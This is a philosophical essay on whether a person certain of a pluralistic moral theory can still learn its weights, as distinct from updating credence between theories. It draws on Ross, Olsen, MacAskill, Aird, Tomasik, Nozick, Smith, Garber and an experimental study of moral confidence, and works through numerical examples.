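# Learning what a pluralistic moral theory says and learning which moral theory is true

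## Pluralistic theories, moral uncertainty and updating

A moral theory is pluralistic if it has more than one basic consideration and none of these reduces to the others. A monist theory has only one. Hedonistic utilitarianism, for example, holds that only pleasure has value in itself, and that friendship and knowledge are worth having for the pleasure they bring. A pluralist might hold that people's welfare matters and that keeping commitments to them also matters, even when doing so makes nobody better off. Monism is simpler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, the difficulty for pluralists is to explain how their basic values relate to one another and how anyone can compare them.

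Someone can accept a pluralistic theory without having that explanation. Such a person is sure that welfare and fidelity both matter, and perhaps that nothing else does, but does not know how much welfare would justify breaking a given promise. This uncertainty about the contents of a theory seems different from being undecided between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, since the pluralist has already settled on a theory. Philosophers have a well-developed way of describing doubt between theories, using degrees of belief that change with the evidence, but it is not obvious that the same description fits doubt about a theory's contents.

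### Ross's prima facie duties

The standard example of a pluralistic theory of duty comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), Ross noted that people who keep a promise normally do so because they made it, without thinking about the total consequences. But someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to help the victims of an accident. A utilitarian would explain this by saying that helping does more good. Ross thought that the person has two separate duties, one to keep promises and one to relieve distress, and that relieving distress is "more of a duty" in the circumstances.

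Ross called these prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty when it is of a morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and would therefore be the agent's actual duty if it were not also of another such kind. A prima facie duty is a real feature of the situation and still counts when something else outweighs it. Ross apologised for the phrase, because it suggests a first impression that might vanish on inspection and because a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty. He listed seven: fidelity, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He did not claim that the list was complete. He came to treat justice and self-improvement as parts of a general duty to produce good, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five.

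To show that fidelity does not reduce to producing good, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to A would bring A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would bring 1,001 units to B, to whom no one has promised anything, with all other consequences equal. If producing good were the only duty, one would have to break the promise. Ross thought only a much larger difference in good would justify breaking it.

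W. D. Ross held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He also thought that the duty not to harm is more stringent than the duty to benefit, and that the duties to keep promises, make reparation and show gratitude generally come before the duty to promote the general good. Beyond that, he saw no general rules for comparing the duties. John Rawls complained in 1971 that a view of this sort is only "half a conception" without a way to weigh its principles.

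Ross thought that the general principles are self-evident to a mature mind, as the axioms of mathematics are. He called judgements about what to do in a particular case "more or less probable opinions". They are uncertain partly because any act affects many people in ways that nobody can trace. But he added that even if we knew all the benefits and harms, we would have no principle from which to deduce that the act is right on the whole. He compared this to judging a poem, where nobody infers the beauty of the whole from a list of its beauties and faults.

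So Ross was in something close to the position at issue, since he was certain of the considerations but had only opinions about how they balance. He said that people who reflect on the competing considerations are more likely to do their duty than people who act on caprice, which suggests that these opinions can improve. He did not ask whether a person who improves them is learning more about a theory they already accept or moving from one theory to another.

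### The weighted sum

Kristian Olsen's dissertation, *Variations on Some Rossian Themes* (2015), defends a reading of Ross on which each prima facie duty has a strength in a given situation. On this reading, an act's balance is the total strength of the duties in favour of it minus the total strength of those against it, and the agent ought to do the act with the highest balance. Some of Ross's wording suggests instead that the agent ought to do whatever the strongest single duty favours. Olsen rejects this rule with an example. If one duty of strength 5 favours an act, and two duties of strengths 4 and 3 favour the alternative, the agent surely ought to choose the alternative.

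In the case where keeping a promise produces 1,000 units and breaking it produces 1,001, Olsen gives strength 100 to the duty to keep the promise and another 100 to the duty not to break it. Keeping it then totals 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 and breaking it 1,001 − 100 = 901. In a second case, breaking the promise saves a life worth 1,000 units, and the same strengths give −900 for keeping it and 900 for breaking it. These totals favor keeping the promise in the first case and breaking it in the second, as Ross wanted.

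Olsen admits that the figure of 100 is largely arbitrary. If we replace 100 with p in both cases, keeping the promise is right in the first case whenever p is above 0.5, and saving the life is right in the second whenever p is below 1,000. So even someone who is sure about both cases can accept values for the strength of a promise that differ by a factor of up to 2,000. Ross's remark that it takes a "much greater disparity" to justify breaking the promise raises the lower limit somewhat, but he gave no number. A person could agree with him about both cases and the whole list of duties and still be very unsure what p is.

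A slightly different model makes this kind of doubt easier to handle. It splits the strength of a consideration into a score, for how well an option does on that consideration, and a weight, for how much the consideration counts. If an option a has scores s₁(a) to sₙ(a) on n considerations, its value is

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The weights are part of the theory's contents. A theory with every weight filled in is a version of the theory, and a pluralist who accepts the considerations but not any particular set of weights has accepted the theory without a version.

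Take a theory with two considerations, respect for persons and welfare. Someone has made a promise and can either keep it or break it in order to help some strangers. Keeping it scores 10 on respect and 0 on welfare. Breaking it scores 0 on respect and 8 on welfare. With weight w on respect and 1 − w on welfare, the values are

V(keep) = 10w and V(break) = 8(1 − w).

Keeping is better when 10w is greater than 8 − 8w, which means w is above 8/18, or about 0.444. Two people who agree on the theory and on every fact of the case will therefore disagree about what to do if one puts w at 0.4 and the other at 0.5.

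Many pluralists would find this model too simple. It fixes the same weights for every situation, and it assumes that the scores for respect and welfare share a scale, which is open to doubt. It also guarantees that a big enough gain in welfare will outweigh any finite loss of respect, as long as welfare has some weight. Some pluralists deny this, either because they follow John Stuart Mill's suggestion that no quantity of a lower pleasure can make up for the loss of a higher one, or because they hold that some values cannot be ranked against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism sums up the appeal of such views: "We do not experience our moral choices as simple additive puzzles." The weighted sum is still useful because it reduces doubt about a theory's contents to doubt about one number. If the idea of learning a theory's contents makes no sense even for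 this model, it probably makes no sense for a more complicated one.

### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that a claim is true has credence 0.8 in it. On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out, a person's credences in a set of possibilities should add up to 1 if exactly one of them must be true.

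Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences when new evidence E arrives. The person drops every possibility that E rules out to credence 0, and then scales up the rest by a common factor until they again add up to 1. For any claim X, the new credence is

Cr′(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E),

provided that the old credence in E was above 0. Bayes' theorem puts the same result in a form that is often easier to use. For rival hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, the new credence in one of them, Hᵢ, is

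Cr′(Hᵢ) = Cr(E given Hᵢ) × Cr(Hᵢ) / [Cr(E given H₁) × Cr(H₁) + … + Cr(E given Hₙ) × Cr(Hₙ)].

Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in a moral theory on which only respect matters and 0.6 in one on which only welfare matters. They then find evidence that would have probability 0.6 if the respect theory were true and 0.3 if the welfare theory were true. Their credence in the respect theory rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 0.57, so they now lean towards respect.

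Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science, and that people should give up a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. On that view, a person might treat a conviction's survival under scrutiny as the evidence E for a moral theory. Other philosophers would dispute this, but the formula doesn't specify where evidence comes from.

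Conditionalization makes certainty permanent. If someone's credence in X is 1, then Cr(X and E) equals Cr(E) for any E, so their new credence in X after learning E, Cr(X and E)/Cr(E), is also 1. A credence of 0 likewise stays at 0. A person who starts out certain of a theory, or of one exact weight, therefore cannot lose any confidence in it by conditionalizing.

The other feature is that the rule permits no change without new evidence, which fits reflection badly. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his theory of general relativity entails an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had recorded the oddity at least fifty years earlier, so he had no new observation, but he was right to become more confident in his theory. The philosopher of science John Earman used the case as an objection to the standard rule. Much moral thinking is more like Einstein's calculation than like an experiment.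 Someone works out what a principle implies, or compares two cases familiar for years, and changes their mind. If that is learning, conditionalization needs some adjustment to describe it, whether the person is learning which theory is correct or what a theory's weights are.

### Expected choiceworthiness

A person whose credence is divided among moral theories needs a further rule to determine what she should do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about the nets but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether buying the meal is permissible.

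Their framework gives Alice a credence in each of several moral theories. Each theory in turn assigns every option a degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, all considerations taken together. By default, they argue, she should choose the option whose expected choiceworthiness is highest. This is the average of the option's choiceworthiness across the theories, with each theory's figure multiplied by her credence in it:

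EC(a) = Cr(T₁) × CW₁(a) + Cr(T₂) × CW₂(a) + … + Cr(Tₙ) × CWₙ(a).

The rule follows the usual advice for uncertainty about facts, which is to average the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. It applies only when each theory has a scale for how much better one option is than another, and those scales can be compared across theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend other rules for when no such average exists.

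Alice's doubt is about how much something counts. So is the doubt in MacAskill and colleagues' other opening example, where a government knows all the effects of a carbon tax but not how to weigh future people's interests against those of people alive now. Both could easily be doubts about weights inside a single theory, but MacAskill and colleagues do not sort them this way when they set out the framework. They normally speak of credence in complete theories, such as a particular form of utilitarianism, but they also allow credence in partly specified theories or single moral claims, such as the claim that killing is equivalent to letting die. That leaves room for doubt about weights without settling whether it is doubt between theories.

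### Alan, and three agents who agree

Michael Aird raised the issue with the example of Alan, who fully believes a pluralistic theory that combines utilitarianism and Kantianism. Another person might instead give some credence to utilitarianism and some to Kantianism, while thinking that at most one of them is true. Aird held that the difference is more than verbal, because Alan has no credence to shift between utilitarianism and Kantianism, though he might revise his view of what the combined theory says.

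Nobody can consistently accept the whole of both Kant's theory and utilitarianism. Kant, as Ross read him, thought that we may never break a promise to relieve distress, while utilitarians think that promises have no independent importance. Alan's theory therefore has to take a consideration from each and let the two trade off. In the promise example, respect represents the Kantian consideration and welfare the utilitarian one. The theory on which only respect matters is related to Kant's but much simpler.

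Three more people face the choice between keeping the promise and helping the strangers. Beth is certain that pluralism is true and that w = 0.4. Carl rejects pluralism and has credence 0.4 in the respect-only theory and 0.6 in the welfare-only theory. Dina is also certain of pluralism but is unsure of the weight, with credence 0.5 each in w = 0.2 and w = 0.6.

Beth applies her version of the theory. Carl averages over his two theories. If Dina treats her two versions the same way, she rates keeping the promise at 2 and breaking it at 6.4 on the version with w = 0.2, rates keeping it at 6 and breaking it at 3.2 on the version with w = 0.6, and then averages the ratings for each act.

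| Agent | Keeping the promise | Breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Beth | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 |
| Carl | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 |
| Dina | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 4.8 |

All three rate keeping the promise at 4 and breaking it at 4.8, so all three will break it. They would agree whatever the scores were. Carl's two theories are the extreme cases w = 1 and w = 0, and his credences give an average w of 0.4. Dina's average is also 0.4. Because an option's value is a linear function of w, averaging its values over several weights gives the same answer as using the average weight once. All three therefore assign 0.4r + 0.6u to any option that scores r on respect and u on welfare. Beth's 0.4 is a weight and Carl's is a credence, but the choices they make under these rules, with their current beliefs, won't reveal the difference.

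They nevertheless view their actions quite differently. Beth is sure that breaking the promise is right, by a margin of 0.8. Carl thinks it 60 per cent likely that he is doing right by a margin of 8, and 40 per cent likely that he is doing wrong by a margin of 10. Dina thinks she is equally likely to be right by 4.4 or wrong by 2.8. Carl and Dina both take what Ross called a moral risk and have reason to find out more before they act, whereas Beth thinks she has nothing left to find out about the weight.

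For Carl, learning more means learning which theory is true. Dina's case is harder to describe. Can she learn what w is without becoming more or less confident in pluralism? If so, does her learning differ in kind from Carl's? And is her doubt best modelled as credence spread over versions of her theory, as in the table?

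## The view that a pluralist who is certain has nothing to update

On one view, a pluralist who is certain of her theory has nothing to update, because weights are part of the theory and evidence only changes how confident someone is that a theory is true. A person who is already certain cannot become more confident.

Aird's remarks about Alan, who fully believes a combination of utilitarianism and Kantianism, suggest this view. Aird said that Alan needs no rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, because he no longer has any. He also said that we cannot represent Alan as coming to believe more strongly in either the Kantian or the utilitarian theory. For the same reason, he thought, we cannot straightforwardly put a value on information about which of the two is true. These were brief remarks in a survey of related concepts, and Aird allowed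 in a note that it might be better to model Alan as unsure between versions of his theory. But there are good arguments that weights are not probabilities, and they go further than he took them.

### Why a weight is not a probability

Beth's weight on respect and Carl's credence in the respect-only theory are both 0.4, partly because we follow the convention of making Beth's weights add up to 1. If she used weights of 4 and 6 instead, she would rate keeping the promise at 40 and breaking it at 48, but she would still rank every pair of options the same way. Carl can't rescale his credences like this, since nobody can be more than 100 per cent confident of anything.

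Inquiry should also affect the two figures differently. Carl thinks the respect-only theory is either true or false, so if he gathers enough good evidence, his credence in it should move from 0.4 to near 1 or near 0. If he were omniscient, he would have no credences between 0 and 1. But if Beth is right, even an omniscient pluralist would still give respect a weight of 0.4.

The two also have different attitudes to the promise once they have broken it. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction and try to make it up to the person who was relying on it. That makes sense for Beth, who thinks the promise counted but something else counted for more. Carl thinks it 60 per cent likely that the promise never mattered in itself. He may worry that he has done wrong, but if the welfare-only theory is true, he has nothing to make up for.

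These arguments explain Aird's second claim. Utilitarianism and Kantianism each contradict Alan's own theory, so if he is certain of his theory, he must think both are false.

### Evidence that moves Carl but not Beth

Beth and Carl make the same choices as long as neither learns anything. Suppose both receive evidence that is twice as likely if the respect-only theory is true as if the welfare-only theory is true. Carl's credence in the respect-only theory rises from 0.4 to 0.571, as in the earlier calculation, but Beth's weight does not change.

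| Agent | Figure for respect after the evidence | Keeping the promise | Breaking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | weight of 0.4 | 4 | 4.8 | break |
| Carl | credence of 0.571 | 5.71 | 3.43 | keep |

Carl did not need evidence as strong as this. He prefers to keep the promise once his credence in the respect-only theory passes 0.444, or odds of 0.8 to 1. His initial odds were 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.667 to 1, so evidence just over 1.2 times as likely on the respect-only theory as on his other theory would have changed his mind. No ratio would be high enough to change Beth's mind, because she has credence 0 in both of Carl's theories and conditionalization keeps it there.

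So an observer who could not distinguish Beth from Carl by a single choice might distinguish them by what they do after an argument or a discovery. This is the best reason to say, as Aird did, that the difference is more than verbal.

However, Beth doesn't update because she is certain, and her weights have little to do with it. Someone certain of the welfare-only theory would ignore the same evidence, and that theory has no weights to set. Beth is certain both that pluralism is true and that w is exactly 0.4, while Dina is certain only that pluralism is true. The example shows that a weight and a credence can respond differently to the same evidence, but it does not show that someone in Dina's position has nothing to learn. Aird's description of Alan does not settle whether he is like Beth or Dina. If he is like Beth, he has nothing to update, but that is true of anyone who is certain of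 everything relevant. If he is like Dina, he still has some moral uncertainty, and Aird's first claim is too quick.

### Values that interact

Carl can match Beth before the evidence arrives because her theory is a plain weighted sum. But many pluralists think values interact. G. E. Moore used the term "organic unity" in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, pleasure is normally good, but many people think a cruel act is worse if the person doing it enjoys it.

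We can add something like this to Beth's theory with a term that multiplies the two scores. If r is an option's score on respect and u its score on welfare, let

V = 0.4r + 0.6u + 0.2ru.

Suppose a cruel act scores −5 on respect and, for simplicity, 0 on welfare if the perpetrator takes no pleasure in it and 5 if he does. Its value is −2 without the pleasure and −2 + 3 − 5 = −4 with it, so the pleasure makes the act worse. For an act that scores 5 on respect, the same gain in welfare raises the value from 2 to 10.

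Carl cannot reproduce this pattern by dividing his credence differently between his two theories. The added pleasure makes no difference on the respect-only theory, and it is an improvement in both cases on the welfare-only theory. As long as he has any credence in the welfare-only theory, he will rate the enjoyed cruelty above the cruelty that nobody enjoys. He could give some credence to the interacting theory itself, but that theory is a form of pluralism.

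Diminishing importance is a weaker case than it first appears. Suppose that each extra unit of respect or welfare matters less than the one before, so that V = 0.5√r + 0.5√u. An option that scores 10 on either consideration and 0 on the other has a value of about 1.58. A compromise that scores 4 on both has a value of 2, so the theory favours it. Carl would never choose the compromise from these three options, because he rates it at 4 whatever his credences are, and he always rates at least one of the extreme options at 5 or more.

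But a different person could match this theory by dividing her credence equally between a respect-only theory that measures choiceworthiness by √r and a welfare-only theory that measures it by √u. Credences can reproduce diminishing importance as long as the value of each consideration depends only on its own score, but they can't reproduce a theory on which the importance of welfare depends on how much respect comes with it. For theories of that kind, weighing considerations differs from being unsure which one matters even before anyone has learned anything.

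### Writers who combine views

Some writers have responded to doubt between two views by accepting a bit of both. Aird's example was Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering. In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Tomasik asks whether suffering matters more in a bigger brain. He sees merit in counting by brain size and also in counting every animal equally. He says that he might go beyond being unsure between these and "care about both simultaneously". An animal with brain size s would then have value

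V(s) = f(s) + w,

where f(s) is the part of its value that depends on brain size and w is a fixed amount for being an individual organism at all.

Tomasik's w is not a credence, because it is in the same units as f(s) and can be far larger than 1. He says that it "needs to be chosen", and he would choose it so that one human's suffering counts for as much as that of perhaps thousands of insects. He compares the result to the Connecticut Compromise, which gave larger American states more seats in the House and every state the same number in the Senate. Giving states equal numbers of senators does not express a probability that all states are equally important.

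In *Is brain size morally relevant*, another essay on the site, Tomasik estimates that a cockroach has about 1 million neurons and a human about 85,000 million. If f(s) is the number of neurons in millions and w is 41.5, a human has a value of 85,041.5 and a cockroach 42.5. That ratio of about 2,000 to 1 is in the range he finds plausible. But a bacterium, which has no neurons, gets 41.5, or 98 per cent of the value of the cockroach. Tomasik raises this problem himself and thinks the result seems wrong. He finds it more plausible that value grows with brain size, but less than proportionally.

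This looks much like learning something about the contents of a theory. Tomasik thought about a case and changed his mind about how the two considerations combine, apparently without doubting that both have some merit. He would not call this discovering a fact, because he holds that the question of how much brain size matters has no right answer and that "it's up to your heart to decide". He still allows for uncertainty about w. He says that someone who denies that there are objective moral truths can assign probabilities to the views they might hold after learning and thinking more, although he thinks that averaging over different values of w runs into a problem about units. So Tomasik has a weight, and he also allows for a separate degree of belief about what the weight should be.

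Aird mentioned Luke Muehlhauser more tentatively, as someone who appears to take a similar approach outside the context of moral uncertainty. Muehlhauser's *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (2018) adapts brainstorming notes that he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, and he says that they do not express his endorsed views. His 2017 report was about which creatures are moral patients, meaning creatures whose interests matter in their own right. The notes are about how to weigh the interests of different kinds of moral patient. Someone could be sure that fish are moral patients and have very little idea how much their interests count compared with ours. Moral weight, like Tomasik's w, is an amount of importance. But it is only a loose parallel to Alan's theory, because it compares kinds of creature rather than moral considerations.

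Robert Nozick was the most explicit about his weights. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he considered two theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, only what an act would bring about matters, while under evidential decision theory, what the act would be a sign of matters too. The theories conflict in Newcomb's problem, where you can take just a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one, since people who do so nearly always find the million.

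Nozick proposed multiplying each decision theory's expected value for an act by a weight and adding the results. He said that the weights measure each theory's legitimate force, not our uncertainty about which theory is correct, and that both theories have some force. Part of his evidence was that people's choices depend on the amounts of money. Someone who takes both boxes for an extra $1,000 may well leave the open one alone if it contains only $1. William MacAskill has since suggested that someone who is unsure which decision theory is right would respond to the stakes in the same way. As with Beth and Carl, we can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is correct.

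None of these three writers uses a weight as a degree of belief that one of the combined views is true. Whether combining views is a good response to doubt is a separate question. Aird described someone who starts with a third of her credence in each of utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics, then moves to two-thirds in a combination of utilitarianism and Kantianism, with virtue ethics still at a third. It is hard to see what would justify this. If I am unsure whether a train leaves at nine or at ten, I have no reason to conclude that it leaves at half past nine. Feeling drawn to two moral theories may be better evidence for a compromise than my doubt about the train, because we would expect to feel drawn to both if both considerations matter. But this is an argument for the combined theory, and she has to weigh it like any other. If she initially gave the combined theory no credence,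 conditionalization could not lead her to it.

### Importance and certitude

The view depends on weight and credence being separate quantities. Michael Smith gave the best-known argument for something like this in 2002. As Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril recount in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* (2022), Smith distinguished three ways in which a moral judgement can vary: importance (how wrong or right someone takes an act to be), certitude (how confident she is in the judgement) and robustness (how stable the judgement is over time). Someone may be just as sure that lying to a friend for selfish reasons is wrong as that killing an innocent person is, yet think the killing much worse, in which case her two judgements have the same certitude but differ in importance.

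Robustness, which differs from both importance and certitude, is how well a credence holds up against new arguments. A student who has thought about promises for a week and a philosopher who has thought about them for twenty years could both have credence 0.4 in the respect-only theory, but a good new argument would probably change the student's credence more. In these terms, Beth's 0.4 measures importance and Carl's measures certitude.

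Smith used the distinction against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are not beliefs but attitudes such as desires or forms of approval. Cognitivists, who think that moral judgements are beliefs, can explain the distinction easily. If someone believes that killing is very wrong, the importance is part of what she believes, and the certitude is how strongly she believes it. A desire does not seem to have enough features to match. Its stability might correspond to robustness, but its strength can't be both the importance of the judgement and its certitude, since these can vary independently. If non-cognitivism were true and had no answer to this problem, it would be hard to say how Beth and Carl differ.

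Non-cognitivists have offered several answers, one of which treats certitude as confidence about something that isn't moral. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder proposed in 2016 that it is confidence about how to classify an act in purely descriptive terms. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson replied in 2017, in a paper on fundamental moral certitude. Dina's case shows why fundamental doubts are difficult for this sort of account. She knows every relevant fact about the promise and the strangers, including that the act would break the promise, but she still doesn't know how much breaking it matters. She seems to have no descriptive question left to be unsure about.

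In 2012, Andrew Sepielli answered by proposing a second kind of degree within the non-cognitive attitude. He starts from an attitude of being for something, such as blaming people who act in a certain way. The certitude of someone's judgement is the degree to which she is for blaming them, and its importance is the severity of the blame she is for. Bykvist and Olson rejected this account too. One difficulty is that credences have a maximum, which is certainty, but it is not clear that anyone can be maximally for something.

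Nicholas Makins suggested in 2021 that certitude depends on ambivalence, or how far someone's motivation to do an act conflicts with her motivation to avoid it. This would make it hard to distinguish Beth from Carl. Beth's motive to help the strangers is only a little stronger than her motive to keep her promise, so she is quite ambivalent, but she isn't uncertain. An account of this kind needs a way to tell whether the conflict comes from having two values or from not knowing which of them is real.

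Even if certitude is some feature of a non-cognitive attitude, we can ask why it should obey the rules of probability. Cognitivists can borrow the usual arguments about belief, the best known of which is that someone whose credences break the rules will accept bets that together are bound to lose her money. In 2019 Julia Staffel examined how the standard arguments carry over to two leading non-cognitivist accounts. Unless certitude obeys these rules, we have no reason to expect Carl's credences of 0.4 and 0.6 to add up to 1, or to change as Bayes' theorem requires.

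These writers all accept that importance and certitude are different, but they disagree about who can explain the difference. Their agreement is good support for the premise that a weight is not a credence, and weaker support for the claim that certitude behaves as a credence should. Cohen and colleagues point out that almost everyone who writes about decisions under moral uncertainty, including MacAskill and colleagues, assumes the second claim, and that few have tried to justify it directly.

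### An experiment on moral confidence

Cohen and colleagues tested whether people's moral judgements behave like probabilities. They looked at one rule, finite additivity, which underlies the requirement that credences in rival possibilities add up to 1. If you know that you will get either tea or coffee, and you are 70 per cent confident it will be tea, you should be 30 per cent confident it will be coffee. Desires don't work like this, because you can want tea very much and coffee just as much.

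In their first study, the researchers checked whether the rule separates beliefs from desires in practice. They gave 389 people a set of everyday dilemmas from a pool of 76, such as whether to take a big trip to India or to South America. Each participant moved a slider to show how much they believed, or how much they desired, that one of the two outcomes would happen. Nobody rated both outcomes of the same dilemma. The researchers averaged the ratings for each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, added each dilemma's two averages, and measured how far the total was from 100. The totals for beliefs were significantly closer to 100 than the totals for desires. It made no difference how important the participants thought the dilemma was.

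The second study, with 355 participants, added moral dilemmas, such as whether one's country should let in refugees from Africa or send them back. Separate groups rated beliefs, desires and moral judgements.

| Type of rating | Average distance of the total from 100 |
|---|---|
| Belief | 7.04 |
| Moral judgement | 10.75 |
| Desire | 16.62 |

Moral judgements were significantly closer to additive than desires were, and they did not differ significantly from beliefs. When the researchers tested directly whether moral judgements and beliefs were alike, the result was inconclusive. But the data fitted the model "moral judgements are like beliefs" about 9.6 times better than the model "moral judgements are like desires".

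In the third study, 717 people rated 21 moral dilemmas. Cohen and colleagues reasoned that people tend to want what they think is right, so desires about moral matters should be more additive than desires about holidays or drinks. They were, and the average desire for each option also correlated with the average moral judgement of it.

These results are interesting but less helpful for telling weights from credences, because nobody rated both sides of a dilemma, so the totals describe groups and not individuals. Suppose half the participants would rate both options at 30 and the other half would rate both at 70. The averages would be 50 and 50, which add up to 100, although no participant's own ratings would. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out ratings at the ends of the scale and near the middle, but this would not rule out a case like this one.

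A more serious problem is that the question about the moral dilemmas can be read in two ways. Participants said to what extent they deemed an act appropriate. (The Hebrew word used in the study has a stronger moral sense than the English one.) Someone could answer with how confident she is that the act is right, or with how strong the reasons for it are. If Beth turned her ratings of 4 and 4.8 into shares of 100, she would put the slider at about 45 for keeping it and 55 for breaking it. Her answers would be perfectly additive, but they wouldn't reflect her confidence, since she is certain.

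One of the study's results suggests that some participants answered in this way. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone who is unsure whether eating meat is permissible. If it is permissible, it has a moral value of 10, and if it isn't, −100. With equal credence in each, its expected moral value is −45. A morally motivated person's desires should follow this average, which depends on importance as well as certitude. Cohen and colleagues took the moral ratings to measure certitude alone, so they were surprised that desires followed the ratings so closely. The result would be less surprising if the ratings also partly reflected importance.

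The study also gave nobody any new evidence, so it could not show whether moral confidence changes as conditionalization requires. To learn more about the difference between Beth and Carl, researchers would have to ask people separately how wrong an act is and how sure they are, then present an argument and see which answer changes.

Smith's distinction supports the opponents of this view as much as its defenders. If importance is part of what someone judges, then she can be more or less confident about it, as she can about anything else she judges. Dina's judgement that respect has a weight of 0.6 is about importance, and her certitude in it is 0.5. She can assign probabilities to different weights even though a weight is not itself a probability.

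## The view that a theory's contents can be learned while belief in the theory stays fixed

Dina is sure of pluralism but unsure of the weight, so she seems to have something left to find out. Learning it may or may not count as finding out what her theory says, depending on what we mean by that phrase.

Suppose Alan got his theory from a book. If the book gives respect a weight of 0.45, he might still not know whether the theory favours keeping his promise, but he can find out by calculating. If he doesn't know what the author meant by an obscure sentence about promises, he can find out by reading more of the author's work. But if the book lists respect and welfare without giving any weights, he might wonder how much each really counts. Neither calculation nor closer reading will tell him that, so he would have to do some moral thinking of his own.

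Alan could learn more in any of these ways without changing his confidence in the theory. Only the case of the missing weights is like Dina's problem, but the other two are easier to understand and help show what is unusual about hers.

### Working out what follows

If respect has a weight of 0.45, keeping the promise has a value of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 and breaking it has a value of 0.55 × 8 = 4.4, so the theory slightly favours keeping it. Someone who knew the weight and the scores but had not multiplied them could easily guess wrong.

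The standard account of credence rules out such a person. It says that someone's credence in a claim is the total of her credences in the possibilities where the claim is true. Since 0.45 × 10 is greater than 0.55 × 8 in every possibility, Alan must give credence 1 to the claim that this theory favours keeping the promise, even before he does the calculation. The usual argument for this requirement is about betting. If Alan's credence in the claim were only 0.7, he should be willing to sell for 70p a ticket that pays its owner £1 if the claim is true. Since the claim is true in every possibility, he would be certain to lose 30p.

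Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), thought that the standard Bayesian account treats two kinds of ignorance differently for no good reason. On that account, it is irrational not to know the smallest prime number above one million (1,000,003), but perfectly rational not to know how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

Ian Hacking had proposed a solution in 1967, which was to count something as possible for a person if she does not yet know that it is false. Alan hasn't done the sum, so in this sense it is possible for him that the theory favours breaking the promise. Accepting a bet that loses in every logically possible case would then show that he is irrational only if he is in a position to see that it will lose.

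Garber considered two ways to model someone who learns that p entails q. One is to treat full coherence as a goal. When she discovers the entailment, she raises her credence in q given p to 1 and then repairs her other credences as well as she can. Garber objected that this gives her almost no guidance, because some of the many possible repairs would raise her confidence in a hypothesis and others would lower it.

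Garber's own solution was to let an agent conditionalize on an entailment as she would on any other evidence. He added sentences of the form "p entails q" to those she can have credences about, and treated them as basic sentences whose truth she does not automatically know. Her credence that p and "p entails q" are both true must equal her credence that p, q and "p entails q" are all true. Garber showed that someone can follow this rule and the ordinary rules of probability and still be unsure what entails what.

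Suppose Alan is certain of the theory with the weight of 0.45. Before doing the sum, he has credence 0.3 that the theory entails that he should keep the promise and 0.7 that it entails that he should break it. Garber's rule then gives him credence 0.3 that he should keep the promise. Once he has done the sum and conditionalized, that credence rises to 1. His credence in the theory stays at 1 throughout, so he has learned what the theory says without changing his belief in it.

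A real person in Alan's position who felt fairly sure that he should break the promise might take the result of the sum as a reason to doubt the theory. Einstein's calculation about Mercury changed his confidence in general relativity, which was possible because he had not been certain of it. Alan was certain of the theory from the start, so he has to accept the result.

Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argued that approaches like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and can't explain how old evidence supports a new theory. He thought classical Bayesians could explain this without such additions. But Alan's case needs much less than Einstein's. We only need to allow that someone can be unsure what a theory implies and then work it out, which people do all the time. A model of rational belief that can't describe this is probably faulty.

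Calculation won't supply a missing weight, though. If Alan's theory specifies only that respect and welfare both have some weight, he can deduce that one option is better than another only when it scores at least as high on both considerations and higher on one. Keeping the promise scores higher on respect and breaking it scores higher on welfare, so he can't deduce which is better.

### What the author meant

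Learning what Ross's theory says can also mean learning what he meant. Olsen reads Ross as saying that the agent adds up the strengths of the duties on each side, and he defends this reading partly from what Ross wrote. He also thinks that other readers have misclassified Ross. He argues that Ross is no more a particularist about our actual duties than a utilitarian is, although many people call him a particularist. (Particularists, roughly, doubt that general principles settle what we ought to do.) More surprisingly, he argues that we have no good reason to call Ross a pluralist on four common definitions of pluralism.

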